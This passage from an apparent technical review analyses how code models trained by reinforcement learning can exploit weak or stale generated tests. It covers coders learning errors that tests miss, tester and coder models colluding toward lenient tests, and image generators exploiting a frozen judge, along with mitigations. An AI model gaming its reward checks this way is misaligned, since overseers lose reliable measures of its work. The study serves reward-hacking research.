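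These results may not generalise far, because the models are small, the tasks are short and the training was brief. The brief training matters for stored tests because it gave the coder very little opportunity to learn a gap in a particular set of tests. Zhang's pass rates and counts of rewarded programs imply that each step used 16 programs, or two groups of eight, so the coder met each task only about three times in 400 steps and six times in 800. A run that goes over the same tests dozens of times could turn out differently.

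The leaky suite also differs from a language model's tests. Its errors, as Zhang describes them, all reward wrong code. A language model also writes tests with wrong expected outputs, which can make a wrong program score higher than a correct one, as Tests 1 and 3 do together. The experiment gives little reassurance about that case.

### Using a frozen tester instead of labelled tests

The label-free run in the CURE paper is more relevant here because a frozen language model wrote its tests. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with CURE for 50 steps to make ReasonFlux-Coder-4B, then used that model's tests to reward Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. For comparison, they trained the same 14B model with rewards from labelled tests. Both runs lasted 150 steps.

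They describe the improvements as comparable on all three measures: the share of problems the model solved in one attempt, the share of its tests that were correct, and its accuracy when it wrote 16 programs and submitted the one that passed the most of 16 generated tests.

The tester successfully supervised a model with many more parameters, but it was by far the stronger of the two, as these averages over the paper's five benchmarks show.

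| Model | Role in the label-free run | Generated tests that are correct | Problems solved in one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | tester before its CURE training | 52.4% | 63.4% |
| ReasonFlux-Coder-4B | frozen tester | 78.5% | 64.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | coder before training | 40.2% | 35.8% |

Qwen3-4B writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers, which probably accounts for much of its lead. The experiment therefore had a strong tester grading a weaker coder, and 150 steps may not have been enough for the coder to catch up. We can't tell from this experiment what happens when the coder is as good as the tester or better.

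The tester may have had another advantage. Wang and colleagues describe only one training set in the main text, 4,500 competitive programming problems from CodeContests. If the label-free run also used those problems, the tester had already trained on them with ground-truth tests. Its tests would then probably be better than on problems without labels, where people would most want to use it.

The improvement in test writing is also a little odd, because elsewhere in the paper, training the 14B model only to write code didn't make its tests more accurate. The label-free run may therefore have trained the model as both coder and tester, using the frozen tester's tests in place of ground truth. That wouldn't reintroduce collusion, because the frozen model would still have written the tests that determined the coder's reward.

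Similar final accuracy is good evidence that any exploitation did little damage within 150 steps, but it doesn't measure exploitation itself. Wang and colleagues don't report how many rewarded programs were wrong or whether that number grew, and they don't specify in the main text whether the tests were stored or fresh. Zhang's comparison of the original tests with a stronger suite would work here too, since the labelled tests were available.

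### How much the frozen tester's quality matters

In *ATGen*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2025) compared three testers as sources of reward for the same coder: ATGen-7B, which they trained themselves; UTGen, which Prasad and colleagues (2025) had earlier fine-tuned on a fixed set of examples; and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with no special training.

ATGen's tester does white-box testing. It receives a task and a faulty program and must write an input and an expected output that expose the fault. Its reward has three equally weighted parts: one for an expected output that agrees with a reference solution, one for a correct test that the faulty program fails, and one for following the required format.

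The faulty programs get harder to catch as the tester improves. When the tester catches one, the training software generates more attempts at the same task with another model, GPT-4o-mini. It looks for an attempt that passes the tester's latest test but fails the human-written tests, and uses that as the next faulty program. Li and colleagues call this an adversarial loop, though GPT-4o-mini only tries to solve the task and isn't learning to fool the tester.

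Asking GPT-4o-mini to insert subtle bugs was cheaper but worked badly. The resulting tester exposed 32.71% of the faulty programs in the evaluation, slightly fewer than a tester trained on the original bugs with no adversarial loop.

The next table gives the results on 911 pairs of tasks and faulty programs.

| Tester (7B) | Tests with a correct expected output | Tests that are correct and expose the fault |
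|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 26.56% | 14.37% |
| UTGen | 31.83% | 16.24% |
| ATGen without the adversarial loop | 71.56% | 34.02% |
| ATGen | 74.42% | 36.99% |

Reinforcement learning raises the share of successful tests by about 20 percentage points over the untrained model, and the harder bugs add about 3 more.

To compare three testers as sources of reward, Li and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct coder with each one. They measured the share of problems each coder solved in a single attempt (pass@1) on two sets of programming problems, APPS and Codeforces. The coder trained on ATGen-7B's tests did substantially better on both sets than the other two coders. All three testers were separate from the coder, so separation alone can't explain the difference.

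The training curves suggest what went wrong with the weaker testers. The coder's total reward was the average of three parts, two of which only checked the format of its answer. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the tester, the coder quickly got full marks on those two parts, and the total levelled off at about 0.7. The third part must then have been about 0.1, which means the coder was passing only about 10% of the tests.

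Lenient tests would have given a high reward, so the low reward suggests that wrong expected outputs caused many correct programs to fail. However, a 3B coder will also have failed plenty of valid tests. UTGen's pass rate was also low and didn't clearly rise, while ATGen's was much higher. The trial is good evidence that a frozen tester has to give correct expected outputs most of the time before a coder can learn much from it. It offers little evidence about whether coders exploit lenient testers, because the weak testers here mostly seem to have been inaccurate.

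The trial has no run in which human-written tests supply the reward, so it doesn't establish Li and colleagues' conclusion that their tester can effectively replace those tests in training. The closest comparison in the paper uses tests to choose between finished programs. On APPS, with ten tests per problem, 35.00% of the programs chosen using ATGen's tests were correct, compared with 30.67% for UTGen's tests and 38.33% for human-written tests.

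Generating more than ten tests brought no further improvement. Li and colleagues attribute this to the tester's training, which rewards it for finding one decisive test. Another possible explanation is that this tester rarely or never catches the remaining errors. In that case, more samples from the same frozen model wouldn't close the gap to human-written tests.

Another of their experiments helps explain such gaps. They trained a version of the tester, without the adversarial loop, that was rewarded for choosing an input that could expose the fault, even if it predicted the wrong output. In 62.56% of cases, the input would have exposed the fault if paired with the right output. But only 30.07% of the tests had the right output and exposed the fault, because the inputs that reveal faults are often corner cases whose answers are hard to work out. A reference solution could supply those answers,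 as in Code-A1, but many tasks where people want generated tests don't have one.

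## How does a frozen tester fall behind a coder that keeps improving?

A frozen tester can become less useful as the coder improves. In the second-largest-value task, for example, Test 1 no longer distinguishes correct programs from incorrect ones once the coder stops writing program C.

As the coder improves, the reward can weaken in three ways. The coder stops making the errors that the tests catch, so the tests miss a larger share of the errors that remain. In more groups, every program passes every test, which leaves GRPO with no reward differences to learn from. Wrong expected outputs also do more harm, because more of the programs they reject are correct.

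### A worked example

The numbers in this example are made up. Suppose correct programs pass the frozen tester's tests 90% of the time throughout training. At first, 30% of the coder's programs are correct, and 20% of the wrong ones pass. Later, 70% are correct. The last two columns differ only in how many of the wrong programs pass.

| | Start | Later, errors as easy to catch | Later, errors harder to catch |
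|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that are correct | 30% | 70% | 70% |
| Wrong programs that pass | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| All programs that pass | 41% | 69% | 81% |
| Accepted programs that are wrong | 34% | 9% | 22% |
| Rejected programs that are correct | 5% | 23% | 37% |
| Discrimination (J) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Groups of eight in which every program passes | 0.1% | 5% | 19% |

The coder improves by the same amount in both later columns, but the tester becomes stale only in the last one. Staleness therefore depends on how the coder's errors change, not on the number of training steps. If a coder trained for 1,000 steps and just made the same mistakes less often, the tests would discriminate as well as before. The tester could fall far behind within 50 steps if the coder learned to avoid all the obvious mistakes.

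The share of accepted programs that are wrong is a poor warning sign, because it falls from 34% to 22% while J drops by more than half. Even if the tests accepted every wrong program, the share would be only 32%, because many more of the programs are now correct. The reward is no better a guide. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that, in an idealised form of training, the overall acceptance rate can only go up, but the wrong share of accepted answers may rise, fall or stay the same.

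Losing the easy errors explains only part of the last column. At the start, 14 of every 100 programs are wrong but pass the tests, and 56 are wrong and fail. If training removed only failing programs, those 14 would make up 47% of the 30 wrong programs left. Reaching 60% takes 18 wrong programs that pass, so the coder must also have started writing more errors that the tests miss. This could happen if it half-fixes some programs, for example by turning program C into program B.

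The flat share of disputed passes in Zhang's experiment with leaky tests doesn't rule out staleness. If training removes rejected programs without changing the mix of accepted ones, that share stays constant even though the tests accept a growing fraction of the remaining wrong programs.

### Groups that all pass, and tests that are wrong

At the start of the example, all eight programs pass in about one group in 1,250. In the last column, all eight pass in nearly one group in five. Groups in which all eight pass produce no update. Both figures treat the programs as independent. Real groups are more uniform, because some tasks are easy and others are hard.

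In the last column, about 87% of the groups that pass contain at least one wrong program, which a better test could have exposed. *EvolveCoder* (Ruan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls the lack of usable differences within groups "vanishing advantage" and says it gets worse as training continues.

As the coder improves, wrong expected outputs become more harmful even if the tester doesn't produce more of them. In the example, the tests reject 10% of correct programs throughout. At the start, only 5% of rejected programs are correct. In the last column, 37% are, so much of what GRPO discourages is correct code.

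The rate of false rejects can also rise. Test 3 expects 4 for [4, 4, 1], so a coder that switches from program B to program A stops passing it. If the frozen tester keeps writing tests that ignore the word "distinct", they will penalise this improvement every time.

Gupta and Joshi report a related pattern in a verifier that judges answers without a reference answer. It wrongly rejected 49.0% of correct answers on the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% on the easiest quarter. This verifier would therefore become less reliable as a model starts solving harder problems.

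The same verifier accepted more wrong answers from stronger models, rejecting 68% of wrong answers from the weakest model but only 17% from the strongest. This is a larger change than in the worked example, but it comes from comparing different models outside reinforcement learning. Gupta and Joshi still regard staleness as a hypothesis for checkers that rely on a reference, such as ground-truth tests.

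More direct evidence comes from training in other fields. In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026), a frozen verifier made more and more errors as the model it judged improved. Updating both models gave better results on all five benchmarks.

In *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, Chen and Pan (2026) trained an image generator against a frozen judge that scored whether images matched their prompts. As the generator changed, the rank correlation between the judge's scores and those of three independent scoring models fell from 0.76 to 0.18. Some of that fall probably came from the generator learning to exploit the judge, rather than from the judge becoming outdated.

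### ZeroCoder's comparison with untrained testers

For code, the closest thing to a test of this idea is an experiment by Fan and colleagues. Their method, ZeroCoder, trains one model as both coder and tester. To find out whether the tester training mattered, they also trained the same models only as coders, in two ways.

In the offline baseline, the untrained model writes one fixed set of tests for each problem before training. In the online baseline, the model writes new tests during training but gets no reward for them. Both baselines give a program a reward of 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise.

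The training problems came from APPS. Each run lasted 150 steps, with eight code samples and eight test samples per problem. The table gives average coding scores across four benchmarks. ZeroCoder has a range of scores because Fan and colleagues tried four versions of its selection rule.

| Model | Before training | Offline tests | Online tests | ZeroCoder, no labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 18.0 | 17.1 | 16.6 | 18.8 to 20.2 |
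| Qwen3-4B | 30.4 | 29.6 | 30.3 | 33.5 to 34.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 34.7 | 31.1 | 32.9 | 35.1 to 39.8 |

All six baseline runs ended with lower scores than the starting model, although one lost only 0.1 points. The 7B model's score fell by a relative 10.4% with offline tests and 5.2% with online tests.

Fan and colleagues suggest that the tester stayed fixed while the coder improved, so the tester's weak tests stopped separating correct programs from plausible wrong ones. They call this only "a plausible explanation", and that caution seems right because they don't report how well the tests separated correct programs from wrong ones at different points in these runs.

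Only the offline baseline has a frozen tester in the sense used here. The online tester shared weights with the coder, so it changed as the coder trained. After online training, the share of Qwen3-4B's tests that were correct on the LiveCodeBench benchmark had fallen from 99.4% to 81.9%. For the 1.5B model, the share had risen from 17.5% to 52.9%, but the coder still got worse.

The tests may also have been too inaccurate from the start. Before training, 69.1% of the 7B model's tests on MBPP were correct. If a program had to pass eight such tests, and their errors were independent, a correct program would be rewarded only about 5% of the time. The coder could then get worse even if the tester never fell behind it.

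ZeroCoder's selection rule is less strict, because a program can belong to the selected group without passing every test. The comparison therefore changes both how programs are rewarded and whether the tester learns. A cleaner experiment would keep ZeroCoder's selection rule, freeze a separate tester, and measure J on the coder's programs every few steps.

Training the tester isn't enough by itself, either. When Fan and colleagues removed the tester's reward for catching deliberately altered programs from the version of ZeroCoder that recalibrates its selection rule, the 7B model's coding average fell from 42.2 to 35.3, barely above its average of 34.7 before training.

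### When the selection rule is at fault

The selector drift that Fan and colleagues found in ZeroCoder is easy to confuse with staleness. With selector drift, the tests may still separate right programs from wrong ones, but the rule for choosing which programs to trust picks incorrect programs.

ZeroCoder can use several selection rules. MaxPass selects the programs that pass the most tests, so it depends on reliable tests. CodeT groups programs with the same pattern of passes and fails and favours large groups that pass many tests. This assumes that correct programs are common enough to form a strong group. B4 uses Bayesian statistics, with a prior assumption about how rarely wrong programs pass wrong tests.

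With the three tests from the second-largest-value task and one copy each of programs A, B, C and D, CodeT chooses A and D, because they pass the same two tests while B passes two on its own. If the coder instead writes B three times and A once, the three copies of B form the largest group and still pass two tests, so CodeT chooses B. Test 2 separates A from B as well as before, and the mistake comes from CodeT's assumption about which programs are common.

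To measure selector drift, Fan and colleagues took 300 random training problems and checked the selected programs against the official tests at each checkpoint. For rules with fixed settings, the noise rate (the share of selected programs that fail) fluctuated and sometimes rose during training. This measure can't fully separate a bad rule from bad tests, since either can lead to selecting wrong programs.

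The remedy, DyB4, changes only the settings of B4. Before each step, it tries 80 combinations of settings on ten labelled problems and keeps the combination whose chosen programs pass the ground-truth tests most often. The noise rate stayed lower than with the fixed rules, which suggests that those rules caused at least some of the noise.

For a fair comparison, Fan and colleagues also let the fixed rules use the ten labelled problems for reward. The 7B model then averaged 42.2 with DyB4 and between 35.0 and 37.4 with the fixed rules. Training on ground truth throughout gave 43.2.

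Differences of two or three points in these results may be ordinary variation between runs. One of the fixed versions of B4 scored 39.8 without labels and 37.1 with ten correct labels, which are unlikely to have made the coder worse. The 7B model's loss of 1.8 points with online tests is smaller than that gap, so it may also be ordinary variation.

### Tests that only confirm correct code

Huang, Yu and Wei (2026) argue in *ACE* that tests with expected outputs become less useful even when the tester is good. These tests can only cover inputs the tester can solve. Once the coder handles those inputs, the tests mostly confirm code that is already correct and stop finding the remaining failures. This fits ATGen's results, where the tester could often find an input that exposed a bug but not predict the correct output.

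The paper's evidence for this is a comparison of coding accuracy over several rounds of training. It doesn't show what share of wrong programs the tests accepted, so it supports the claim only indirectly.

ACE avoids the problem by leaving the expected output out of its tests. One model writes 16 programs and 16 test inputs per problem, using a separate set of small trainable add-on weights for each role. A program passes a test if it finishes normally within the time and memory limits. The tester learns to generate inputs that crash some programs but not others, and to avoid inputs that every program passes. ACE discards inputs that crash every program, because they are probably invalid.

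This catches crashes and endless loops, but not wrong answers. Program B returns 5 for [5, 5, 3] without crashing, so it would pass. Invalid inputs can even make correct programs fail and wrong ones pass. Given [4, 4], which breaks the rule that the list must contain two different values, the correct programs A and D would crash and the wrong programs B and C would return 4. ACE tries to filter out such inputs, but one that got through would look like an excellent test.

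ACE therefore still needs ground-truth tests. It keeps a program for training only if the program passes at least 80% of these tests and survives at least 30% of the generated inputs. The coder then learns by imitating the best of these programs, at most two out of 16, rather than through GRPO.

The share of CodeContests problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved in one attempt rose from 41.7% to 46.7% over five rounds. Accuracy improved little after four or five rounds, even though the tester was still learning.

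The ACE experiment most relevant to frozen testers left the tester untrained. ACE trains separate add-on weights for the coder and the tester, so this version probably comes close to freezing the tester. The table shows the share of problems solved in one attempt.

| Version of ACE | Training problems | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 46.2% | 34.8% |
| Random test inputs | 41.8% | 30.7% |
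| Tester not trained | 40.8% | 24.9% |

This result supports updating the tester less strongly than it first appears to, because the random inputs also came from a generator that didn't learn, and they did better than the untrained tester. Something other than staleness must account for much of the difference. It is also unclear why the full method scores 34.8% here but 46.7% in the main results, when both figures are for the 4B model after five rounds. The 34.8% is also lower than the score reported before any training.

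### Making the tests harder in rounds

EvolveCoder improves the tests before the coder's training begins. Ruan and colleagues started from five public collections of programming problems and had GPT-4.1-mini rewrite each problem and write about 20 tests for it. They also collected 64 programs per problem, eight from each of eight open models, and used them to revise the tests over three rounds.

In each round, the test-writing model looks for weaknesses in the current tests in two ways. In one, it receives the two most successful programs and three that pass very different sets of tests, and tries to write tests for cases not yet covered. In the other, it receives five programs with nearly identical results on the current tests. At least one program must pass each new test, and at least one must fail it.

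| Revision rounds | Tests per problem | Qwen3-4B after training on these tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.76 | 46.6 |
| 1 | 20.87 | 47.2 |
| 2 | 28.39 | 48.5 |
| 3 | 35.04 | 49.0 |

The last column shows the average of five coding scores, which was 44.8 before training. The original tests raised it by 1.8 points and the three revisions by another 2.4. Meanwhile, the average share of the collected programs that passed fell from 43.80% to 31.22%.

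These results are good evidence that harder tests help, though the number of tests also more than tripled and the number of problems grew by about 15%, so the improvement may not come entirely from harder tests. They are weaker evidence about staleness, because the 64 programs stay the same in every round and the tests stay fixed once the coder starts training. The experiment shows that tests aimed at existing weaknesses are a better starting point than tests written from the problem alone.

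A falling pass rate could also mean that more tests are wrong. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge this and can't guarantee that the tests are correct. They mainly guard against wrong tests by deleting any test that fewer than 10% of the programs pass. With 64 programs, this rule would delete a correct test that only six of them pass, even though that test might be the one needed to expose a widespread error. It would also keep a wrong test if seven programs shared its mistake.

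### When to refresh a frozen tester

During a run, researchers can train the coder for a while, update or replace the frozen tester, and freeze it again. If they use stored tests, they can revise those instead. If they update the tester at every step, this becomes the continuous adversarial training used in Code-A1.

Refreshing the tester every few hundred steps is easy to organise, but how stale it is depends on the coder's errors, so a fixed schedule will sometimes be too early or too late. A rise in the number of groups that pass every test is easy to detect, since the training software already has the results, but it can also happen without staleness. In the worked example, such groups become about 60 times more common even when the tester is not stale.

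Researchers could get a better signal from a small set of problems with trusted tests by running the tester's tests on the coder's latest programs for those problems and calculating J. With ten problems and eight programs for each, a fall in J from 0.7 to 0.3 would be about three standard errors if the programs were independent. Programs for the same problem tend to share mistakes, so using more problems would be safer.

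A fall in J doesn't mean the old tests should be discarded. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) explains why, using checkers that each test for one requirement. In one experiment, a checker judged whether answers to school maths problems had the right format. Its AUC is the chance that it scores a successful answer above an unsuccessful one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Training raised the share of successful answers from 30% to 65%, and the checker's AUC on new answers fell from 0.92 to 0.51.

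The checker still recognised badly formatted answers almost perfectly. The model had nearly stopped producing them, so most of the remaining failures were well-formatted answers with the wrong number. If q is the share of failures that already meet the checker's requirement, even a perfect checker has an AUC of

AUC = 1 − q/2

After training, q was 0.96, so a perfect checker would have scored only 0.52.

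Refreshing the checker on the latest outputs can then make it worse, because those outputs contain few examples of the old failure. In a separate experiment with heart recordings, Cieślak and Łubiński found this decline in every paired comparison and prevented it by keeping old failures in the training data. Similarly, in code, if a refresh replaced the tests that catch program C with tests aimed only at program B, the coder could go back to writing C without losing reward. New tests should therefore be added to the old ones, at least until there are too many to run.

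Running the tests probably takes up much of the time. In ZeroCoder with DyB4, an average step for the 7B model took 574 seconds, including 32 to write the programs and tests, 273 to run them against each other, 205 to create and test the altered programs, and 11 to recalibrate the selection rule. Adding tests also slows every later step, and EvolveCoder's final sets have more than three times as many tests per problem as its initial sets.

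Another drawback of refreshing the tester often is that the coder can influence it again. The danger depends on where the expected outputs come from. If a reference solution supplies them, the coder's programs affect only which bugs the new tests target. If the coder's majority answer supplies them and most of its programs are copies of B, a refresh would spoil Test 2 just as a faulty reference solution would. The more often the tester refreshes, the sooner such mistakes get into the reward.

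Chen and Pan tested this kind of refresh on their image generator, over five rounds of 2,000 steps. After each round, they updated the judge on the generator's latest images, using the judge's own scores as labels, and froze it again. Each refresh temporarily made the judge agree more closely with the independent scorers, but the best correlation in each round fell from 0.50 to 0.19 over the five rounds.

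Gupta and Joshi describe an even tighter feedback loop, in which a model's own majority answer served as the answer key throughout training. The accuracy of the rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within roughly 260 steps, while the rewards themselves kept rising. They also cite a case in which updating the scorer helped. When a model's confidence in its own answers served as the reward, a frozen scorer broke down after about 100 steps, while one that updated with the model lasted 150. However, updated scorers of this kind collapsed in longer runs elsewhere.

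Chen and Pan got better results by bringing in outside evidence. They let the judge change with the generator for 250 steps, froze it, and then sent about one image in 16 to the independent scorers. A second copy of the judge kept changing with the generator, and when its scores moved unusually far from the frozen judge's, the system collected more outside scores. On two image models, this worked better than having an external judge score every image. The equivalent for code would be to check a sample of each refreshed tester's tests against reference solutions, concentrating on tasks where the old and new testers give different results.

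## What changes when the tester is a separate model with its own objective?

Training the tester alongside the coder can keep its tests from becoming outdated, but even with separate weights, the two models can drift together if both get more reward when programs pass.

Suppose that in the second-largest-value task, the coder writes program B 60% of the time and program A otherwise. A separate tester now writes the tests. As in the earlier example of a shared misreading, all the test inputs have a repeated largest value and 60% of the tests misread the task as B does, so GRPO moves the coder towards B. If the tester earns a point whenever a program passes, it averages 0.6 points for a misread test and 0.4 for a correct one, so it moves towards writing misread tests. Training ends with a pass rate of 100% and no correct programs. If B programs and misread tests had each started at 40%, the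 same rewards would have removed the mistake.

If the tester instead earns a point whenever a program fails, lenient tests are no longer rewarded, but wrong tests still can be. While most programs are copies of B, correct tests fail the most programs, and the coder learns to write A. Once most programs are A, misread tests fail the most programs, so the tester switches to those and the coder moves back towards B. Game theorists call this matching pennies, after a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, so neither can settle on one side of the coin.

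A reference solution breaks the cycle by removing or correcting the misread tests. The tester can then earn points only from bug B, and when the coder stops writing B, the tester has to find another bug.

Giving the tester its own weights and giving it a reward opposed to the coder's are separate changes. Code-A1 makes both, as does UTRL, the method in *Learning to Generate Unit Test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and Lee, 2025). TCS, from *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), rewards tests for breaking programs but uses one model to write both the programs and the tests.

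### One training step in Code-A1

Wang and colleagues trained pairs of Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on 9,688 hard questions with reference solutions from the KodCode collection. They first used some supervised training to teach the tester the required format. After that, each step handles a question as follows.

1. The coder writes eight programs.
2. For each program, the tester reads the question and the program and writes eight sets of five tests. The prompt labels every program "Buggy Code", even if it is correct.
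3. The training software checks the tests against the reference solution and corrects wrong expected outputs, as described earlier. A corrected test still counts as invalid in the tester's reward.
4. Each program runs on its own new tests and on tests from the Mistake Book, a store of tests that earlier programs for the same question failed.
5. The software calculates the rewards, updates the store and trains both models.

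Let h be the share of stored tests that a program passes, p the share of new tests it passes, and v the share of new tests that are valid. The rewards are

coder's reward = (h + p) / 2

tester's reward = 0.5v + 0.5 × (h − p + 1) / 2

The coder's p is averaged over all eight sets written for its program, while the tester's p covers one set. If the store has no tests for the question, the coder's reward is p and the tester's is 0.5v + 0.5(1 − p), as in the earlier calculation.

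Wang and colleagues describe the difference between h and p as a signal of whether the new tests are harder than the old ones. But h is the same for all eight sets that GRPO compares for one program, so subtracting the group's average removes h. The store therefore affects the tester's training mainly by halving the weight on p.

That makes the tester more cautious. In a set of five tests, a wrong expected output lowers the tester's reward by 0.1. Making the program fail one more test raises it by 0.1 if the store is empty but only 0.05 if it isn't. Suppose the tester can choose between an easy input, which it always answers correctly and the program passes, and a hard input that the program is certain to fail. With stored tests, the hard input gives a higher reward on average only if the tester predicts its output correctly more than half the time.

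For each question, Code-A1 generates eight programs and eight sets of tests per program, or 64 sets in all. To balance the training, it updates the tester using the sets for only one program, the one whose sets have the most varied rewards. This tends to skip programs that the tester can learn little from, such as a correct program, which passes every valid test.

### Which parts of Code-A1 matter?

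Wang and colleagues removed three parts of the method in turn and retrained the 1.5B models. The coding average covers three benchmarks, including HumanEval+. The last column is the tests' accuracy multiplied by their mutation score, so it is high only when the tests are both correct and good at catching bugs.

| Version | HumanEval+ | Coding average | Test accuracy | Accuracy × mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
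| Before training | 63.42 | 51.21 | 16.29 | 3.63 |
| Full Code-A1 | 72.69 | 56.95 | 27.05 | 7.14 |
| Tester can't see the program | 68.66 | 55.00 | 23.77 | 5.59 |
| No Mistake Book | 69.66 | 55.78 | 25.50 | 6.99 |
| Tester doesn't predict outputs | 70.69 | 56.59 | 11.18 | 2.43 |

Hiding the program from the tester lowered coding scores the most. This version still had two models with opposed rewards, but its average was slightly below the 55.88 of the self-play baseline, whose tester also couldn't see the program. So separate weights and opposed rewards brought no visible benefit here without white-box testing. HumanEval+ fell by four points, but MBPP+ fell by only 0.34. The paper gives one result per version, so some of these gaps may be ordinary variation between runs.

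Removing the Mistake Book lowered the HumanEval+ score by three points and barely changed the tester. Wang and colleagues conclude that the Mistake Book keeps the coder from forgetting how to avoid old bugs. Another possible explanation is that stored tests let GRPO compare programs on the same tests, which white-box testing otherwise prevents. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The Mistake Book also had little time to have an effect. Training ran for 111 steps of 256 questions, about three passes over the training set, and stored tests first came into use at step 38, when questions began to repeat.

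In the last version, the tester wrote only inputs and the reference solution supplied the outputs. The average coding score hardly changed, but the tester became worse at predicting outputs than it was before training because it no longer practised that skill. For someone who wants a better coder and has reference solutions, the tester helps mainly by choosing good inputs. Predicting outputs matters more if the tester will later work without a reference.

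The balance between validity and difficulty, which the formula above weights equally, also matters. When Wang and colleagues set the weight on validity to 0, the last column of the table fell from 7.14 to 3.94, hardly better than before training. A wrong prediction then carries no penalty, because the software corrects it anyway. The tester's answers became more random, and it found difficult tests more by chance than by learning what makes a test difficult. With a weight of 1, the tester converged on trivial tests, as described earlier. Of the three settings they tried, 0.5 worked best for both models, but they left many values on either side untested.

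### UTRL trains the two models in turns

In UTRL, the tester and the coder both start as Qwen3-4B. They train on 15,249 tasks with reference solutions from TACO, a collection of competitive programming problems. The tester sees only the task. UTRL needs reference code but no ground-truth tests, whereas Wang and colleagues designed CURE to need the tests but not the code.

The tester's reward is a weighted sum of a discrimination reward and a validity reward. A test is valid if the reference solution passes it. The discrimination reward is the fraction of eight sampled programs that fail at least one valid test. The validity reward is the number of valid tests divided by the number written, or by 12 if the tester wrote fewer than 12. For example, if the tester writes 12 tests, eight are valid, and five of the eight programs fail at least one valid test, the discrimination reward is 5/8 and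 the validity reward is 8/12. With weights of 0.85 and 0.15, the total is about 0.63.

The minimum of 12 keeps the tester from getting the full validity reward with only a few tests. Without it, two valid tests would get a validity reward of 1 instead of 0.17. When Lee and colleagues removed the minimum, the tester ended up writing only two or three basic tests copied from the problem statement. This happened even though validity had a small weight, perhaps because the copied tests already caught many of the coder's wrong programs. Code-A1 avoids the same problem by requiring exactly five tests per set.

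They also varied the weight on discrimination, training a tester for 50 steps with each setting. The last column shows how often the tester's tests picked out a correct program from 32 written by Qwen3-4B.

| Weight on discrimination | Valid tests | Chosen programs that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.3% | 12.4% |
| 0.85 | 57.2% | 13.7% |
| 1 | 49.7% | 12.3% |

As in Code-A1, both extremes did worse than a mixture, but the differences are small. The gap between 12.4% and 13.7% is about 12 of the 945 evaluation tasks.

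In UTRL's main run, the tester trained for 50 steps, then the coder for 330, then the tester for another 170. The tester was frozen while the coder trained, which makes the run a useful test of staleness. The tester's discrimination reward was 0.626 before the coder's training and 0.375 afterwards, on the trained coder's programs.

Some of this fall reflects the coder's improvement, because correct programs can't fail valid tests. But the paper's results imply that the share of problems the coder solved in one attempt rose only from about 7% to 15.3%, which can explain at most about eight of the 25 points. If both measurements used the same tasks, the tests caught roughly 67% of wrong programs at first and 44% later. That drop is more direct evidence of staleness than the final coding scores in ZeroCoder's baselines, but it doesn't show whether the coder had learned what this tester misses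 or had just stopped making easy mistakes. Running the tester on programs from a coder trained with ground-truth tests would help distinguish the two.

Retraining the tester on the new programs raised its reward from 0.375 to 0.447, recovering less than a third of the loss. A third round brought no notable improvement. Lee and colleagues suggest that a larger tester could improve for longer, but they don't test this.

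UTRL still produced a useful tester. Using its tests to choose from 32 programs written by Qwen3-8B gave a correct program 14.9% of the time, compared with 9.8% for the untrained tester's tests, 13.3% for GPT-4.1's and 20.3% for ground-truth tests.

The coder also did well, scoring 15.3%, close to the 15.9% that the same model reached when trained on ground-truth tests. A coder trained on GPT-4o's tests stayed below 12%. Better tests are a more likely reason than the one given on the project page for *Learning to Generate Unit Test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which is that adaptive tests drive continued improvement. The main run doesn't support that explanation, because it had only one phase of coder training, against a tester that didn't change. The reference solution also removed invalid tests from UTRL's coder reward, and the paper doesn't mention a similar check on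 GPT-4o's tests.

### TCS teaches correct tests before counterexamples

TCS uses a single model to write both programs and tests for specific programs. As in CURE's main run and CoVer, only ground-truth tests count towards the coder's reward, so TCS can't show whether generated tests are safe to use in that reward. It is relevant here because it shows how to train a tester to find failures.

In stage 1, the tester is given a task and a program that the model wrote recently. It earns 1 point if the reference solution passes its test and the test isn't copied from an example in the task. In stage 2, the programs are limited to those that run but fail at least one ground-truth test, and the tester earns the point only if the reference solution passes its test and the program fails it.

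The order matters because GRPO gets no training signal from a group in which every reward is zero. Suppose the tester initially predicts 20% of outputs correctly, and 5% of its correct tests expose the bug. Then 1% of its tests would succeed in stage 2. With 16 tests per group, as in TCS, and assuming the tests are independent, about 85% of groups would contain no success, compared with about 3% under the stage 1 reward. If stage 1 raised accuracy to 75%, the share of stage 2 groups with no success would fall to about 54%, even if the tester had become no better at choosing inputs.

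Xu and colleagues observed this problem when they started training with the stage 2 reward, which stayed sparse for many steps. They switched stages when about 75% of the tests in the training batches were correct. The 1.5B model reached this level after 200 of 450 steps, and the 7B model after 40 of 200. Both were versions of Qwen trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and the training set contained 6,318 TACO problems.

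Their theory gives each stage a purpose. Let α be the share of tests with a wrong expected output. For each wrong program, calculate the share of tests that are correct and that it fails, and let δ be the smallest of these shares. If K independent tests choose among N programs, at least one of which is correct, and δ is greater than α, then

chance of choosing a wrong program ≤ (N − 1) × exp(−K(δ − α)² / 2)

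Stage 1 should lower α, and stage 2 should raise δ. The gap δ − α plays the same role as μ in the CURE paper, but under the pessimistic assumption that every wrong test favours the wrong program. The guarantee is weak in practice, because with 16 programs and 16 tests the bound is below 1 only if δ exceeds α by more than about 0.58.

Training raised the 7B model's single-attempt accuracy on TACO from 14.36% to 24.09%. When the model's own tests were used to select among 16 programs, training raised accuracy from 18.67% to 35.35%. Supervised training on a fixed collection of similar counterexamples reached 18.92% and 27.32%, respectively, so updating the examples as the model changed may have helped.

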